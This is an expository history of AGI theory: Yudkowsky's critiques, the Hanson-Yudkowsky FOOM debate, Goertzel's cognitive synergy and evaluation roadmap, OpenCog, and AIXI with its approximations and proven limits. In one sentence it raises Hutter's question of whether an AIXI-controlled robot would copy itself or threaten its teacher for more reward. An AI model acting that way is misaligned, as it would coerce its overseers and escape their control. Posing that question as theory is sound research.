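Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the book's sharpest criticism of earlier AI research. He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that then hoped to build AGI itself. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) blamed much of the field's record on "physics envy", the search for one simple process that would explain all of intelligence. Physicists have often explained many phenomena with one equation. In his view, AI researchers had hoped to do the same by declaring, for example, that brains are parallel or that minds work by deduction, and expecting everything else to follow.

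He argued that this kind of discovery wouldn't help much even if it were true. Someone who knows that a bicycle consists of atoms still doesn't know which atoms to use or where to put them. He also thought that the parts of a mind depend on one another like the organs of a body. Without a heart, the whole body stops working rather than becoming slightly less efficient. He added that having many parts doesn't explain intelligence either, since they have to be the right parts doing the right things.

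Yudkowsky thought physics envy also explained why AI projects so rarely built on one another. A researcher who treats an idea as the essence of intelligence will build a program around it, find that the program isn't intelligent, and discard the idea instead of keeping it as a tool for whatever it does well. His main example was EURISKO, whose self-modifying heuristics could at least have helped other programmers tune their settings.

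A second explanation in the same chapter fits the facts better. The techniques that did spread, such as search trees, neural networks and genetic algorithms, are useful without a large existing system around them. EURISKO's source code wasn't public, and Yudkowsky guessed that its design was far too complex for anyone to rebuild in an afternoon. Those two obstacles would have discouraged reuse even if researchers hadn't envied physicists.

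His history is also too sweeping. He described most of AI's first fifty years as a search for a unifying principle. That fits much of the publicity about perceptrons, but Newell and Simon had denied that there was any "intelligence principle", and Minsky had written a book against the idea.

### The argument from evolution

Yudkowsky drew on evolutionary biology to argue that intelligence has many interdependent parts. If an eye needed five genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each gene were present independently in 20% of a population, the chance that an animal had all five would be 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. Even if each gene were present in 90% of the population, only 59% of the animals would have a complete eye. So when an organ depends on many genes, nearly every member of the species must have nearly all of them. Yudkowsky concluded that all people share a great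 deal of complicated mental machinery, and that the differences between a bright person and a dull one are comparatively superficial.

His other premise was that evolution has no foresight. A new part spreads only if it is immediately useful alongside the parts that already exist. Evolution therefore builds on whatever is there and does not particularly favor simple designs. General intelligence appeared only after the ancestors of humans had accumulated many mental tools for other purposes.

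The calculation about the eye is correct, but it doesn't fully support Yudkowsky's argument. It shows that people share their mental machinery, but not how complicated that machinery is. If human intelligence came from a single learning mechanism, natural selection would have spread that mechanism to everyone too.

The premise about foresight gives better support for a complicated brain, but it also limits the comparison with the heart. Evolution could only have produced eyes through useful stages, such as a patch of light-sensitive cells that lets an animal tell day from night without a lens. Partial minds must have been useful too. Yudkowsky could reply that they weren't *generally* intelligent, which is true of chimpanzees by human standards, but a chimpanzee can do many things that a tester could measure.

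Brain injuries provide a more direct check. In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing much of the hippocampus from both sides of his brain. Afterward Molaison could hardly form any new memories of events, but he could still talk and reason, and he scored above average on intelligence tests. Some children with similar damage from early in life have gone to ordinary schools and learned to read. Evidently not every part of the brain is as essential as the heart, though some parts may be, since damage elsewhere can be far more disabling.

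Even a perfect account of the brain wouldn't establish how an AI must be built, because engineers don't have to copy evolution. Yudkowsky accepted that builders could depart from the human design, but wrote that they should worry about leaving out something important. His example was that early researchers had left out the senses and failed to produce general intelligence. He admitted that this argument was far too general, since they had also left out walking on two legs.

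### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Soon after the chapter appeared online, a reader named Emil Gilliam remarked that Yudkowsky's plan for an AI looked a lot like his description of a human mind. Yudkowsky answered that engineers wouldn't understand a completely alien design well enough to build it. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky dismisses that answer as an excuse. He writes that people who don't understand flight suppose a flying machine needs feathers, while those who do can build one in many shapes.

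He changed his mind while writing a science-fiction story about a device that forces certain outcomes without thinking. Human intelligence, natural selection and the imaginary device worked in different ways, but all three steered events towards a small set of outcomes. He called anything that does this an optimisation process. His version for an AI takes in sensory information, uses a model to predict the results of possible actions, ranks those results with a scoring rule, and acts to bring about the ones that score best.

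A reader called Roko objected that a mathematically simple idea was starting to look like the answer to everything, as a new hammer makes everything look like a nail. This was close to accusing Yudkowsky of physics envy. But "optimisation process" describes what a system achieves, not how. Latch, the invented puzzle-solver, would be an optimisation process whether it steered its blocks into a target arrangement by splicing or by blind search. One could therefore accept the later definition and still believe that an intelligent system needs many parts.

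By the end of 2008, his expectations about how to build one had shifted further. He wrote that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture and that architecture is "mostly about deep insights".

### Deep insights or accumulated content

Yudkowsky wrote this during a long argument with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on a blog they had shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. They argued about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson thought this depended on how much of a mind's ability comes from its architecture and how much from its content. He used "architecture" for a system's most important and least modular features, and "content" for the many small features, including knowledge, that builders can add bit by bit.

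Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would together make it 2²⁰, or about a million, times as effective. If each insight made the system only 10% better, together they would improve it less than sevenfold. Hanson thought even a millionfold improvement wouldn't be nearly enough for one project to overtake everybody else, and he saw no evidence that there was such a series of discoveries to be found in AI research.

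Hanson compared designing a mind to designing New York. The city's land is worth trillions of dollars because of how the people and businesses on it are organised, but nobody has a deep theory of cities that would let them build a vastly better one from scratch. Cities work well because people have got many details right. Hanson described minds, too, as full of parts that depend on one another, and he concluded that designers can only improve them gradually. In 2002 Yudkowsky had started from the same premise and reached almost the opposite conclusion, that designers should plan all the parts together from the beginning.

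Yudkowsky's best evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has a broadly similar structure, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one scientist. He inferred that fairly small changes in brain design had produced an enormous gain in ability. Hanson replied that the main human advantage was culture. Language let people pass on what they learned, so knowledge accumulated over thousands of generations. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he attributes language and culture to several modest improvements in the brain rather than to a clearly different architecture.

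People differ from chimpanzees in both brain and culture, so comparing the two species can't by itself separate the effects of each. In the twentieth century, psychologists came closer by raising a few young chimpanzees at home, almost like children. The chimpanzees had access to human culture but never learned to talk. Something about the brain therefore has to be in place before culture can have its effect, although the experiments don't show how large or how simple the difference in the brain is.

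The argument became more heated over Cyc. Hanson thought Lenat had drawn a reasonable lesson from EURISKO, that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Yudkowsky considered Cyc's knowledge fake. In his 2002 chapter he had imagined engineers who didn't understand addition and tried to store every sum as a separate fact. For 32-bit numbers they would need about 18 billion billion entries, whereas a simple adding circuit can compute any of the sums. He thought Cyc's builders were making a similar mistake with common sense.

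He also proposed replacing Cyc's English names with random symbols, much as McDermott had suggested, to see what the program could still do. Hanson answered that a person whose every word turned into a random symbol couldn't hold a conversation either. That is a fair objection to using the test on a system meant to communicate, but it doesn't address the point about addition, which is that a system can store a huge number of facts and still lack the process that generates them.

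*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a forum essay from the time of OpenAI's language model GPT-4, compares Yudkowsky's and Hanson's predictions with later events. It finds that Yudkowsky made the better forecast about Cyc and Hanson made several other better ones. Hanson expected AI designs to become more alike, so that an improvement to one would help the rest, and this largely happened. Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer of 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind roughly as capable as a human's, but progress after 2012 relied on enormous increases in computing power.

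The essay's author found it harder to decide whether human content mattered. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero supports Yudkowsky, because it reached superhuman strength at the board game Go without studying any human games. GPT-4 learned from a large fraction of everything people have written, which supports Hanson, and this is the stronger evidence because language models are far more general than a Go program.

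### Why Goertzel thought intermediate tests would mislead

Yudkowsky told Hanson in a comment that general AI mostly doesn't work until all its parts are in place. Goertzel had a similar belief, which he called cognitive synergy, and used it to explain why the new field had so little to show. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) give an example of a system with ten components in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* The system has human-level intelligence with all ten, is badly impaired with eight, and can hardly do anything with six or seven.

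The table compares this with an additive model, in which each component contributes a tenth of the result. Goertzel and Wigmore give no scores, so the synergy column uses the simple assumption that each missing component halves the result.

| Components in place | Additive model | Synergy model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 1.6% |
| 6 | 60% | 6% |
| 8 | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

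Suppose a narrow program written for one test, such as answering questions about a story, scores 55%. Under the additive model, the unfinished AGI overtakes it when the sixth component is added. Under the synergy model, the AGI stays behind until the tenth component is added, so an investor who compared the two every year would back the narrow program until the AGI was complete.

Synergy by itself doesn't guarantee this result, because a narrow program might be even worse than the unfinished AGI. Goertzel and Wigmore therefore added an assumption and called the combination "tricky cognitive synergy". They supposed that for any given task, somebody can build a system that is much simpler than any six of the ten components and does the task much better than those six. They argued that a component of an AGI is harder to build than one that works alone, because it has to exchange information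 with many others. They had found this in their own work on OpenCog, Goertzel's main AGI project. If the assumption holds for every task, narrow programs will win every intermediate test, meaning any test of partial progress toward general intelligence.

Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that AGI developers shouldn't worry much about producing impressive intermediate results. They acknowledged that they had proved nothing and said they would celebrate if somebody found a good measure of progress. But if a good design produces weak results until it is nearly finished, as they argued, and a bad design always does, nobody can tell from weak results which kind they have.

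Suppose an investor gives a design a 10% chance of being sound. Under tricky synergy, a half-built system might produce weak results 95% of the time if the design is sound and 99% of the time if it isn't. After seeing weak results, the investor should lower the estimate only from 10% to 9.6%. If progress were additive, a sound design might produce weak results at that stage only 20% of the time, and the investor should lower the estimate to about 2%. Under tricky synergy, weak early results barely count against a project, but the investor also has no reason to raise the estimate above 10% until the project is almost complete.

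The argument also assumes that the only useful comparison is with a narrow program. A team can instead compare its system with last year's version. In the synergy column, the score doubles with each component, and a sensitive enough test would detect these gains long before the system could beat any other. The test would show no progress only if the score stayed at exactly zero until the system was complete.

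### What the critics proposed instead

Readers of the blog post and members of an AGI mailing list suggested several solutions. Russell Wallace thought the difficulty lay simply in the word "general". Because a single test shows little about what else a system can do, he suggested combining many different ones. Tim Tyler added that a computer could generate the tests, a method Legg had already reported using.

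Goertzel replied that somebody would still have to decide how much each test counts. Suppose one system scores 90 on language and 30 on finding its way around a house, while another scores 50 and 60. If both tests count equally, the first wins 60 to 55. If language counts for a quarter of the total, the second wins 57.5 to 45. Goertzel also warned against borrowing tests designed for people. People who are good at verbal analogies tend to have many other abilities, but the programs that solved analogy problems reasonably well could do nothing else useful.

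A collection of specialised programs could also do well on an average of many tests. Goertzel suggested preventing this by giving systems a wide variety of unannounced tasks and watching them learn. This is a held-out test of the ability to learn, and it weakens his claim that intermediate progress is almost impossible to measure. He predicted that AGI systems would do very badly on it until they reached a critical level of completeness, then jump sharply, and then improve steadily. That prediction is valuable because it can be tested. If a system improved gradually as its builders added components, that would count against strong synergy.

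Another reader, Josh Jordan, asked about the Hutter Prize, a competition to compress a large sample of text. A program that predicts text well can compress it well, so steady improvement might indicate growing intelligence. Goertzel expected small gains to come from minor technical tricks and large gains from something like a human mind, and thought there might be no feasible path in between. Language models later followed such a path, gradually getting better at predicting text and gaining broader abilities as they improved.

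Richard Loosemore, an AGI researcher with a background in cognitive psychology, wanted to see how a system had acquired its skills. He would be interested in a robot that could make coffee in a strange kitchen only if the same robot had learned its way up to that task. Goertzel pointed out that a programmer could fake such a history by building in all the skills and releasing them gradually. This would be much harder if outsiders chose what to teach the robot next, because the programmer wouldn't know which skills to build in.

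Loosemore shared Goertzel's pessimism about testing and went further. He pictured two spaces, one of every possible design and the other of every possible behaviour. Engineers usually hope that a small change in design will produce a small change in behaviour, so that they can improve a system step by step. Loosemore argued that intelligent systems often don't work this way. A slightly better behaviour might require a completely different design, and programmers adjusting the old one would get stuck without knowing why. He thought evolution had reached a region of designs, near that of the human brain, where small improvements could be made, so he proposed staying as close to the brain's design as possible.

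Loosemore's reasoning is sound for somebody who can copy the brain's mechanisms. But he planned to start from the findings of cognitive psychology, which mostly describe how people behave. By his own account, two systems with similar behaviour can have very different designs, so matching the psychology doesn't ensure that a program's design is close to the brain's. He also had no measurements of how common the dead ends were. The neural networks that later succeeded are a partial counterexample, because they are trained through a huge number of small changes to their weights, most of which alter the network's behaviour only slightly.

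### The roadmap of 2012

In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Adams, Arel and colleagues tried to find a form of testing that researchers with rival theories could accept. The paper, which had twelve authors including Goertzel, grew out of a 2009 workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee. Their final goal was Nils Nilsson's standard that a general system should be able to learn most of the jobs people are paid to do.

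The group listed 14 areas of competence, including perception, memory, reasoning, social interaction, emotion and building things. They then described situations in which a system would need several of these at once:

- learning unfamiliar video games from the picture, the sound and the score
- taking part in a preschool, as a robot or as a character in a virtual world
- working through a school reading course
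- retelling a story as a film, or describing a film in words
- studying in a high school class with human students
- making coffee in a stranger's home, a test suggested by Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple

Each situation contains smaller tasks. In the preschool, for example, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam watches. Sam leaves, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. The system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. In the coffee test, the robot has to knock at the door, explain itself, find the kitchen, and cope if a piece of the coffee maker is missing. It must also recognise when it has come to the wrong house.

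As part of the compromise, the roadmap lets researchers develop the abilities in any order, because some wanted to start with vision and movement and others with language and logic. The group also decided against turning the roadmap into a competition, because the rules would have favoured some approaches over others.

Adams and colleagues offered a rough scale of progress. A system that performed well on tasks covering 25% of the 14 areas would represent interesting progress, 50% would be very substantial progress, and at 90% its creators could say they were almost there. The scale is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's argument a year earlier that a sound design could be more than half finished and still do hardly anything.

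The scale also has the opposite weakness, because a team could write seven separate programs and add a switch that sends each task to the right one. Adams and colleagues acknowledged this danger, which they called the "big switch statement", but replied that many of their tasks require learning, so even the separate programs would have to be fairly flexible. Their stronger defence is the coffee test, where the robot needs vision, speech, planning and manners at once, without being told which problem it is facing. They suggested giving systems a few dozen related tasks in a setting chosen from a broad class, such as preschools, rather than in one known in advance.

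They acknowledged that their list of abilities was intuitive and probably neither necessary nor sufficient for general intelligence. They also overestimated how hard the first steps would be, warning that even Pong, a simple tennis game from 1972, might be too difficult to start with. Within two years, a DeepMind neural network had learned to play Pong better than people, using only the screen and the score. DeepMind used the same design for several other Atari games but trained a new network for each. The method therefore met the roadmap's requirement for a general way of learning, but it didn't carry skills from one game to the next.

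### What OpenCog and Hyperon have shown

OpenCog was Goertzel's attempt to achieve cognitive synergy. He and his colleagues released it as free software in 2008, using code from Novamente. Its parts share one store of knowledge, a network of linked items called the Atomspace. One part reasons about probabilities, another searches for useful small programs, and a third selects which items the computer should focus on. In principle, these parts help one another. If the search part is looking for a program to make a virtual dog fetch a ball, the reasoning part might identify a similar earlier task, and the attention part could then direct the search towards programs that worked before.

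Goertzel's team built a virtual dog, at first with Novamente's software, that learned tricks such as fetching through imitation and praise. Researchers also used OpenCog's program-finder to look for patterns in genetic data. OpenCog's most famous use was in Sophia, a talking robot made by Hanson Robotics, where Goertzel was chief scientist. Sophia impressed television audiences, but many of its public remarks were scripted, and Goertzel said it wasn't AGI. None of these cases is good evidence for synergy, because the dog's world was tiny, the genetic work relied mainly on one component, and viewers couldn't tell what OpenCog contributed to the robot.

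Around 2020 the developers began to rebuild the system as OpenCog Hyperon, because the old software had become slow and hard to extend. Hyperon has its own programming language, MeTTa. MeTTa programs are part of the same network that holds the system's knowledge, so the system can examine and rewrite its own procedures, as EURISKO did with its heuristics. An early version came out in 2024. Demonstrations since then have mostly been small, such as examples of reasoning and simple agents in game worlds. By the end of 2026, neither OpenCog nor Hyperon had shown the sudden jump in general ability that Goertzel predicted in 2011.

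His theory allows for this, since he can say that the system is still incomplete. But the developers could test cognitive synergy before the system is complete. They could run three of Hyperon's components on tasks chosen by outsiders, testing each component alone, each pair, and all three together. If all three together solved many problems that no single component or pair could solve, that would be evidence that the parts help one another. Hyperon can also use language models, so the developers would have to run the same tests with the language model switched off, or its abilities could easily be mistaken for synergy.

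## A mathematical definition of the ideal agent and attempts to run it, 2000 to 2026

Goertzel expected general intelligence to come from many parts working together. Marcus Hutter, a contributor to Goertzel's 2007 book, instead defined a perfectly intelligent agent in a single formula, which he published in 2000, and called the agent AIXI. Nobody can run AIXI, because it would need unlimited computation. But it is the most exact grand unified theory in AI's history, so Hutter and others have proved much about what the agent would do, including some results that count against it.

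### Predicting with every possible program

AIXI makes its predictions with a method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff had attended the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that many people regard as the birth of AI. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) complains that the field then built on logical deduction instead of the learning from data that Solomonoff proposed.

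Solomonoff treated every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where some data came from. For a string of zeros and ones, the method works like this:

1. Give each program a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is its length in bits. A 10-bit program weighs 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program weighs about a millionth.
2. Discard every program whose output disagrees with the data so far.
3. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that print 0 next, and do the same for those that print 1. Each total's share of the sum is the probability of that bit.

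The weights favour simple explanations without excluding complicated ones. A program of L bits has weight 2⁻ᴸ, which is the probability of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit.

If a 1,000-bit program produces the data, the method makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the data go on. Suppose the program has N bits and the method always predicts the bit with more weight behind it. Each time it is wrong, it discards at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at no more than 1, so after N mistakes no more than 2⁻ᴺ is left. The true program alone has that much weight, so no program that disagrees with it can remain, and the method makes no further mistakes.

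### From prediction to action

Hutter added actions and rewards. In each cycle the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. A program now takes the agent's actions as its input and prints observations and rewards. In cycle k of a life of m cycles, AIXI takes this action:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2⁻ᴸ

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of every program q that fits both the agent's history and one imagined future of actions a, observations o and rewards r. The square brackets hold the total reward in that future. The sums that alternate with maximums average over what the environment might do, and the maximums pick the best action at each point.

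Suppose an agent can press a red or a blue button to earn points. It has pressed red once and earned 1 point. Infinitely many programs fit that history, but three are enough for an example.

| Program | Length | Weight | Share of total | Points for each press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 bits | 1/16 | 4/7 | Red 1, blue 0 |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 2/7 | Red 1, blue 2 |
| C | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1/7 | 1 for the first press of either button, then 0 |

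If the agent has one press left, red is worth 6/7 of a point on average, because A and B both give 1 point for it. Blue is worth 2/7 × 2 = 4/7, so AIXI presses red.

If AIXI has three presses left, the best plan that starts with red is worth 3 × 6/7, or about 2.6 points. If it starts with blue and blue pays 2, B must be the true program, and two more presses of blue bring the total to 6. If blue pays nothing, the agent can go back to red, which earns 2 points under A and none under C. The average for starting with blue is 2/7 × 6 + 4/7 × 2, or about 2.9 points, so AIXI tries blue. The formula has no separate rule for exploring. AIXI explores whenever the expected gain from the information exceeds the points given up to get it.

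### What Hutter proved, and why nobody can run it

Hutter proved that AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions accurately and that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI also earns the highest expected reward when performance is averaged over all computable environments with the same weights, though this follows almost directly from the definition. Hutter therefore called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, while acknowledging that it is a formal definition rather than an algorithm.

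In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same weighting into a measure of intelligence. An agent's score is the sum, over all computable environments, of 2⁻ᴷ × V, where K is the length of the shortest program for the environment and V is the agent's expected total reward there, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. In a rough example, A, B and C are the only environments, each agent makes three presses in each, and rewards are not rescaled. An agent that always presses red earns 3, 3 and 1 points, so it scores 3/16 + 3/32 + 1/64 = 19/64. An agent that tries blue first and then adapts earns 2, 6 and 1, so it scores 21/64.

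AIXI cannot be run because its predictions depend on what every program would print next. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them. A computer could get closer to the right weights by running more programs for longer, but it could never determine how close it was. Planning also faces Lighthill's combinatorial explosion. With four actions and 16 possible responses in each cycle, there are about 10¹⁸ possible sequences over ten cycles.

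### The version that learned to play Pacman

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues, 2009) replaced both parts with approximations a workstation could run.

For learning, they replaced the set of all programs with a set of prediction trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones. For example, a very small tree might give the next bit a 90% chance of being 1 if the last bit was 1, and a 30% chance if it was 0. Context tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression, can quickly average the predictions of an enormous number of these trees, giving more weight to smaller ones.

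For planning, the team used Monte Carlo tree search, which had recently done well in programs that play Go. It simulates a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures, concentrates on the actions that look promising, and averages the rewards. The agent couldn't search far enough ahead to capture the full value of exploring, so the team also made it take random actions during training.

They tested the agent on eight small games and a version of Pacman, without giving it the rules. It came close to the best possible score on all eight small games, and matched or beat two other learning programs. They also tested a version that replaced the tree search with a simpler planner, which tried each possible next action and followed it with random moves.

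| Game | Cycles of experience | Average reward with tree search | Average reward with simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Three-card poker | 5 million | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Only the extended tiger game clearly needed the tree search. The agent sits in front of two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a pot of gold. Listening usually reveals where the tiger is but works only while the agent is sitting, and the agent must stand up to open a door, so it has to take several steps in the right order to succeed. In the other games the simpler planner did almost as well, which Veness and colleagues attributed to their modest choice of games. The scores are therefore good evidence for the learning method but weak evidence for the planning.

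Pacman was much harder, with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent could sense only nearby walls, food it could see or smell, and ghosts in its line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

Hutter wrote that this work had finally muted the criticism that his approach was only a theory. It showed that a program with AIXI's outline can learn several games from scratch. But the team chose separate settings for each game, including how many recent bits to use and how far ahead to plan. More seriously, prediction trees lack the universality that made AIXI interesting. For example, a very short program can print 100 zeros followed by a one, repeated forever, so Solomonoff's method would soon predict that sequence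 perfectly. A tree that uses only the last 96 bits gets the same input after 96 zeros as after 100, so it can never give the one more than a 20% chance. The team also said that their agent couldn't realistically cope with real images or sound.

Hutter thought it would be sensational if a single algorithm learned hundreds of arcade games by trial and error, and he thought a variant of AIXI might do it. DeepMind soon made progress towards this with its Atari-playing networks, but they weren't approximations of AIXI.

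### Legg's limits on simple predictors

Legg (2006) had already found a reason to doubt that a computable version of Solomonoff's method could be both simple and powerful. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, he counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, with no limit on the time or data it uses.

For every predictor, there is a sequence on which all its predictions are wrong, because each bit is the opposite of what it predicts. The program that generates this sequence consists of the predictor and a few fixed instructions, so it is barely longer than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to n bits must therefore be at least about n bits long. Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits can do this.

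He then proved that, beyond some value of n, nobody can prove that a particular predictor has this power. Suppose such a proof existed for n = 1,000,000. A short program could list every proof in the formal system, stop at the first one showing that a particular predictor has this power, and print that predictor. The program would need only some fixed instructions and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write, so it would be a short description of the predictor. But by the first theorem, the predictor has no description much shorter than a million bits, so no such proof can exist. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable formal systems.

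He concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. A predictor can still work, and people can still test it, even if no one can prove that it works. His conclusion was surprising for one of the field's leading theorists, and it supports the people who wanted to start with programs.

The theorems rule out a short program that eventually learns every sequence up to a high level of complexity, but they don't rule out a simple theory of intelligence. Solomonoff's theory is simple, and the theorems don't apply to it because it isn't computable. The sequences that short predictors can't learn are also very slow to generate. Legg showed that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. For the hundredth bit, that allows about 10³⁰ steps, which would take a computer doing a billion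 billion steps a second about 40,000 years. The sequences people encounter are far easier to compute. But Legg's predictor tries every program of up to n bits, so it is also too slow to use. In practice, the obstacle to a simple universal predictor is computing time, which the theorems don't cover.

Legg's theorems require a powerful predictor to be complex, but they allow a short learning program to produce one from data. The code that trains a language model is tiny compared with the finished model, because most of the model's complexity comes from its training text.

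### How the choice of machine can ruin AIXI

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. If a machine had a built-in instruction for printing the digits of π, its program for π would be very short. In theory, this matters little for prediction, because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translating program of fixed length. Changing the reference machine, the one used to measure lengths, therefore adds at most a fixed number of mistakes.

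Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI has no such protection. Suppose that on a different reference machine the two-button game has a fourth candidate, D, which is only 1 bit long. Under D, red pays 1 point, but a single press of blue ends all rewards forever. D has a weight of 1/2, or 32/39 of the new total. The agent now always presses red, however many presses remain, because the danger under D outweighs the possible gain under B. Pressing red never provides evidence against D, since A, B and D all predict the same result. If B is the true program, the agent earns half of what it could throughout its life.

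A predictor doesn't get trapped like this because it receives the right answer after every guess, while an agent observes only the results of the actions it takes.

Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable way of behaving, some reference machine makes AIXI follow it as long as the expected reward stays above a chosen threshold. If an agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly, AIXI with the wrong machine may get only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing. The bad machine can still be similar to the good one in one respect, since for a threshold of 0.001 it needs at most ten extra bits to run any program written for the good one.

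These results also undermine the claims that AIXI is optimal. Every agent is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because for any agent some environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else. The Legg and Hutter measure also depends on the reference machine. With some machines, an agent that does nothing can score almost as high as any agent can, and an AIXI built on a different machine can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is "a relative theory".

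One response is to allow only natural reference machines, but nobody has found a convincing definition of "natural". Another is to add exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts for a while as if it were true. In the example, the agent would pick B about one time in twenty and discover that blue gives a reward of 2. But if D were true, the same experiment would permanently end its rewards. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent that explores enough to overcome any bad starting point has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are probably very harmful or dangerous.

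### Hutter's case for starting at the top

Hutter's argument for starting with a theory still holds despite some of this. He wrote in 2012 that most AI research works from the bottom up, by improving algorithms on particular problems. He preferred to start from a complete definition and derive practical approximations from it. His model for this was minimax search, the rule for perfect play in games such as chess, which programs approximate because they can't search to the end of the game. He accepted that a theory of human intelligence would probably be messy, but saw no reason why ideal rational behaviour shouldn't have a short description, as many complicated physical phenomena do. He compared his theory's position in AI to that of string theory in physics.

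An exact definition also lets people replace vague arguments with mathematics. Hutter asked, for example, whether a robot controlled by AIXI would copy itself or threaten its teacher to get more reward. Researchers were also able to prove that AIXI depends on its reference machine. Nobody could have proved anything so definite about Minsky's society of mind. But the result also weakens Hutter's claim that AIXI, unlike other theories, leaves no important choices open.

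The comparison with chess gives reason for caution, because defining ideal play was easier than building a program that played well. Claude Shannon described how a computer could play chess by approximating minimax in 1950, 47 years before Deep Blue's victory. AIXI also leaves out the central problem under Pei Wang's definition of intelligence, because it has unlimited resources.

In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, call AIXI the best understood limit of machine intelligence. But they say that scalable, practical algorithms derived from it remain elusive, and that Hutter's theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't directly provide a recipe for building an engine. They also note that AIXI isn't among its own hypotheses because it is uncomputable. It therefore can't represent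 itself as part of the world or reason correctly about another AIXI, a problem that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* tries to solve.

### Training neural networks on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind tried a different route to Solomonoff's predictor in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They generated random programs, ran them, and trained neural networks to predict the output. Each program appears roughly in proportion to the weight Solomonoff gave it, so a network that predicted the output as well as possible would have to behave like his weighted mixture, even though nobody had programmed the mixture into it.

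The team used a programming language with seven instructions and stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols of output. Most random programs do nothing interesting, so they changed the sampling to produce 137 times as many interesting ones, and proved that in theory the mixture remains universal. They compared several kinds of network, including transformers, which today's language models use, and LSTMs, an older kind that reads a sequence one item at a time.

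The clearest test used a simpler source of data, for which context tree weighting is the best possible predictor. The largest transformer and LSTM matched it almost exactly. No such comparison is possible for the output of random programs, because nobody can compute the ideal predictions. Larger networks did better on this output, and all of them beat a rough benchmark based on the lengths of the programs. Transformers trained on random programs also became slightly better at 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols did badly on sequences of 1,024, whereas a network that had learned the underlying programs should have been able to continue. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks have Solomonoff's universality.

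Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, showed that a network can come close to the ideal predictor on average and still be useless in some rare environments. If the network's average loss is within 0.01 bits of the ideal mixture's, its total squared error, averaged over environments by weight, is at most 0.007 higher than the ideal predictor's. But in an environment with a weight of about one in a million, whose opening symbols are equally rare, the network's total error can be more than 5,000, while the ideal predictor's is at most about 14. Training hardly penalises such failures, because the network almost never sees that environment.

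The choice of reference machine also matters more for approximate predictors. If two machines' program lengths differ by up to ten bits, switching between them can multiply the effect of the network's imperfection by as much as 4¹⁰, or about a million. Li and Teng suggest giving important but rare kinds of task a larger share of the training data, because the guarantee then depends on that share rather than on how common the tasks originally were.

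Genewein and colleagues extend the argument to language models. They suggest that a model trained to predict a large part of the internet is a limited approximation of universal prediction, and that adding planning to it would give something like AIXI. The planning might not need a huge search. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI, a variant that predicts its own future actions instead of searching through every possibility. Genewein and colleagues call their arguments incomplete and inconclusive.

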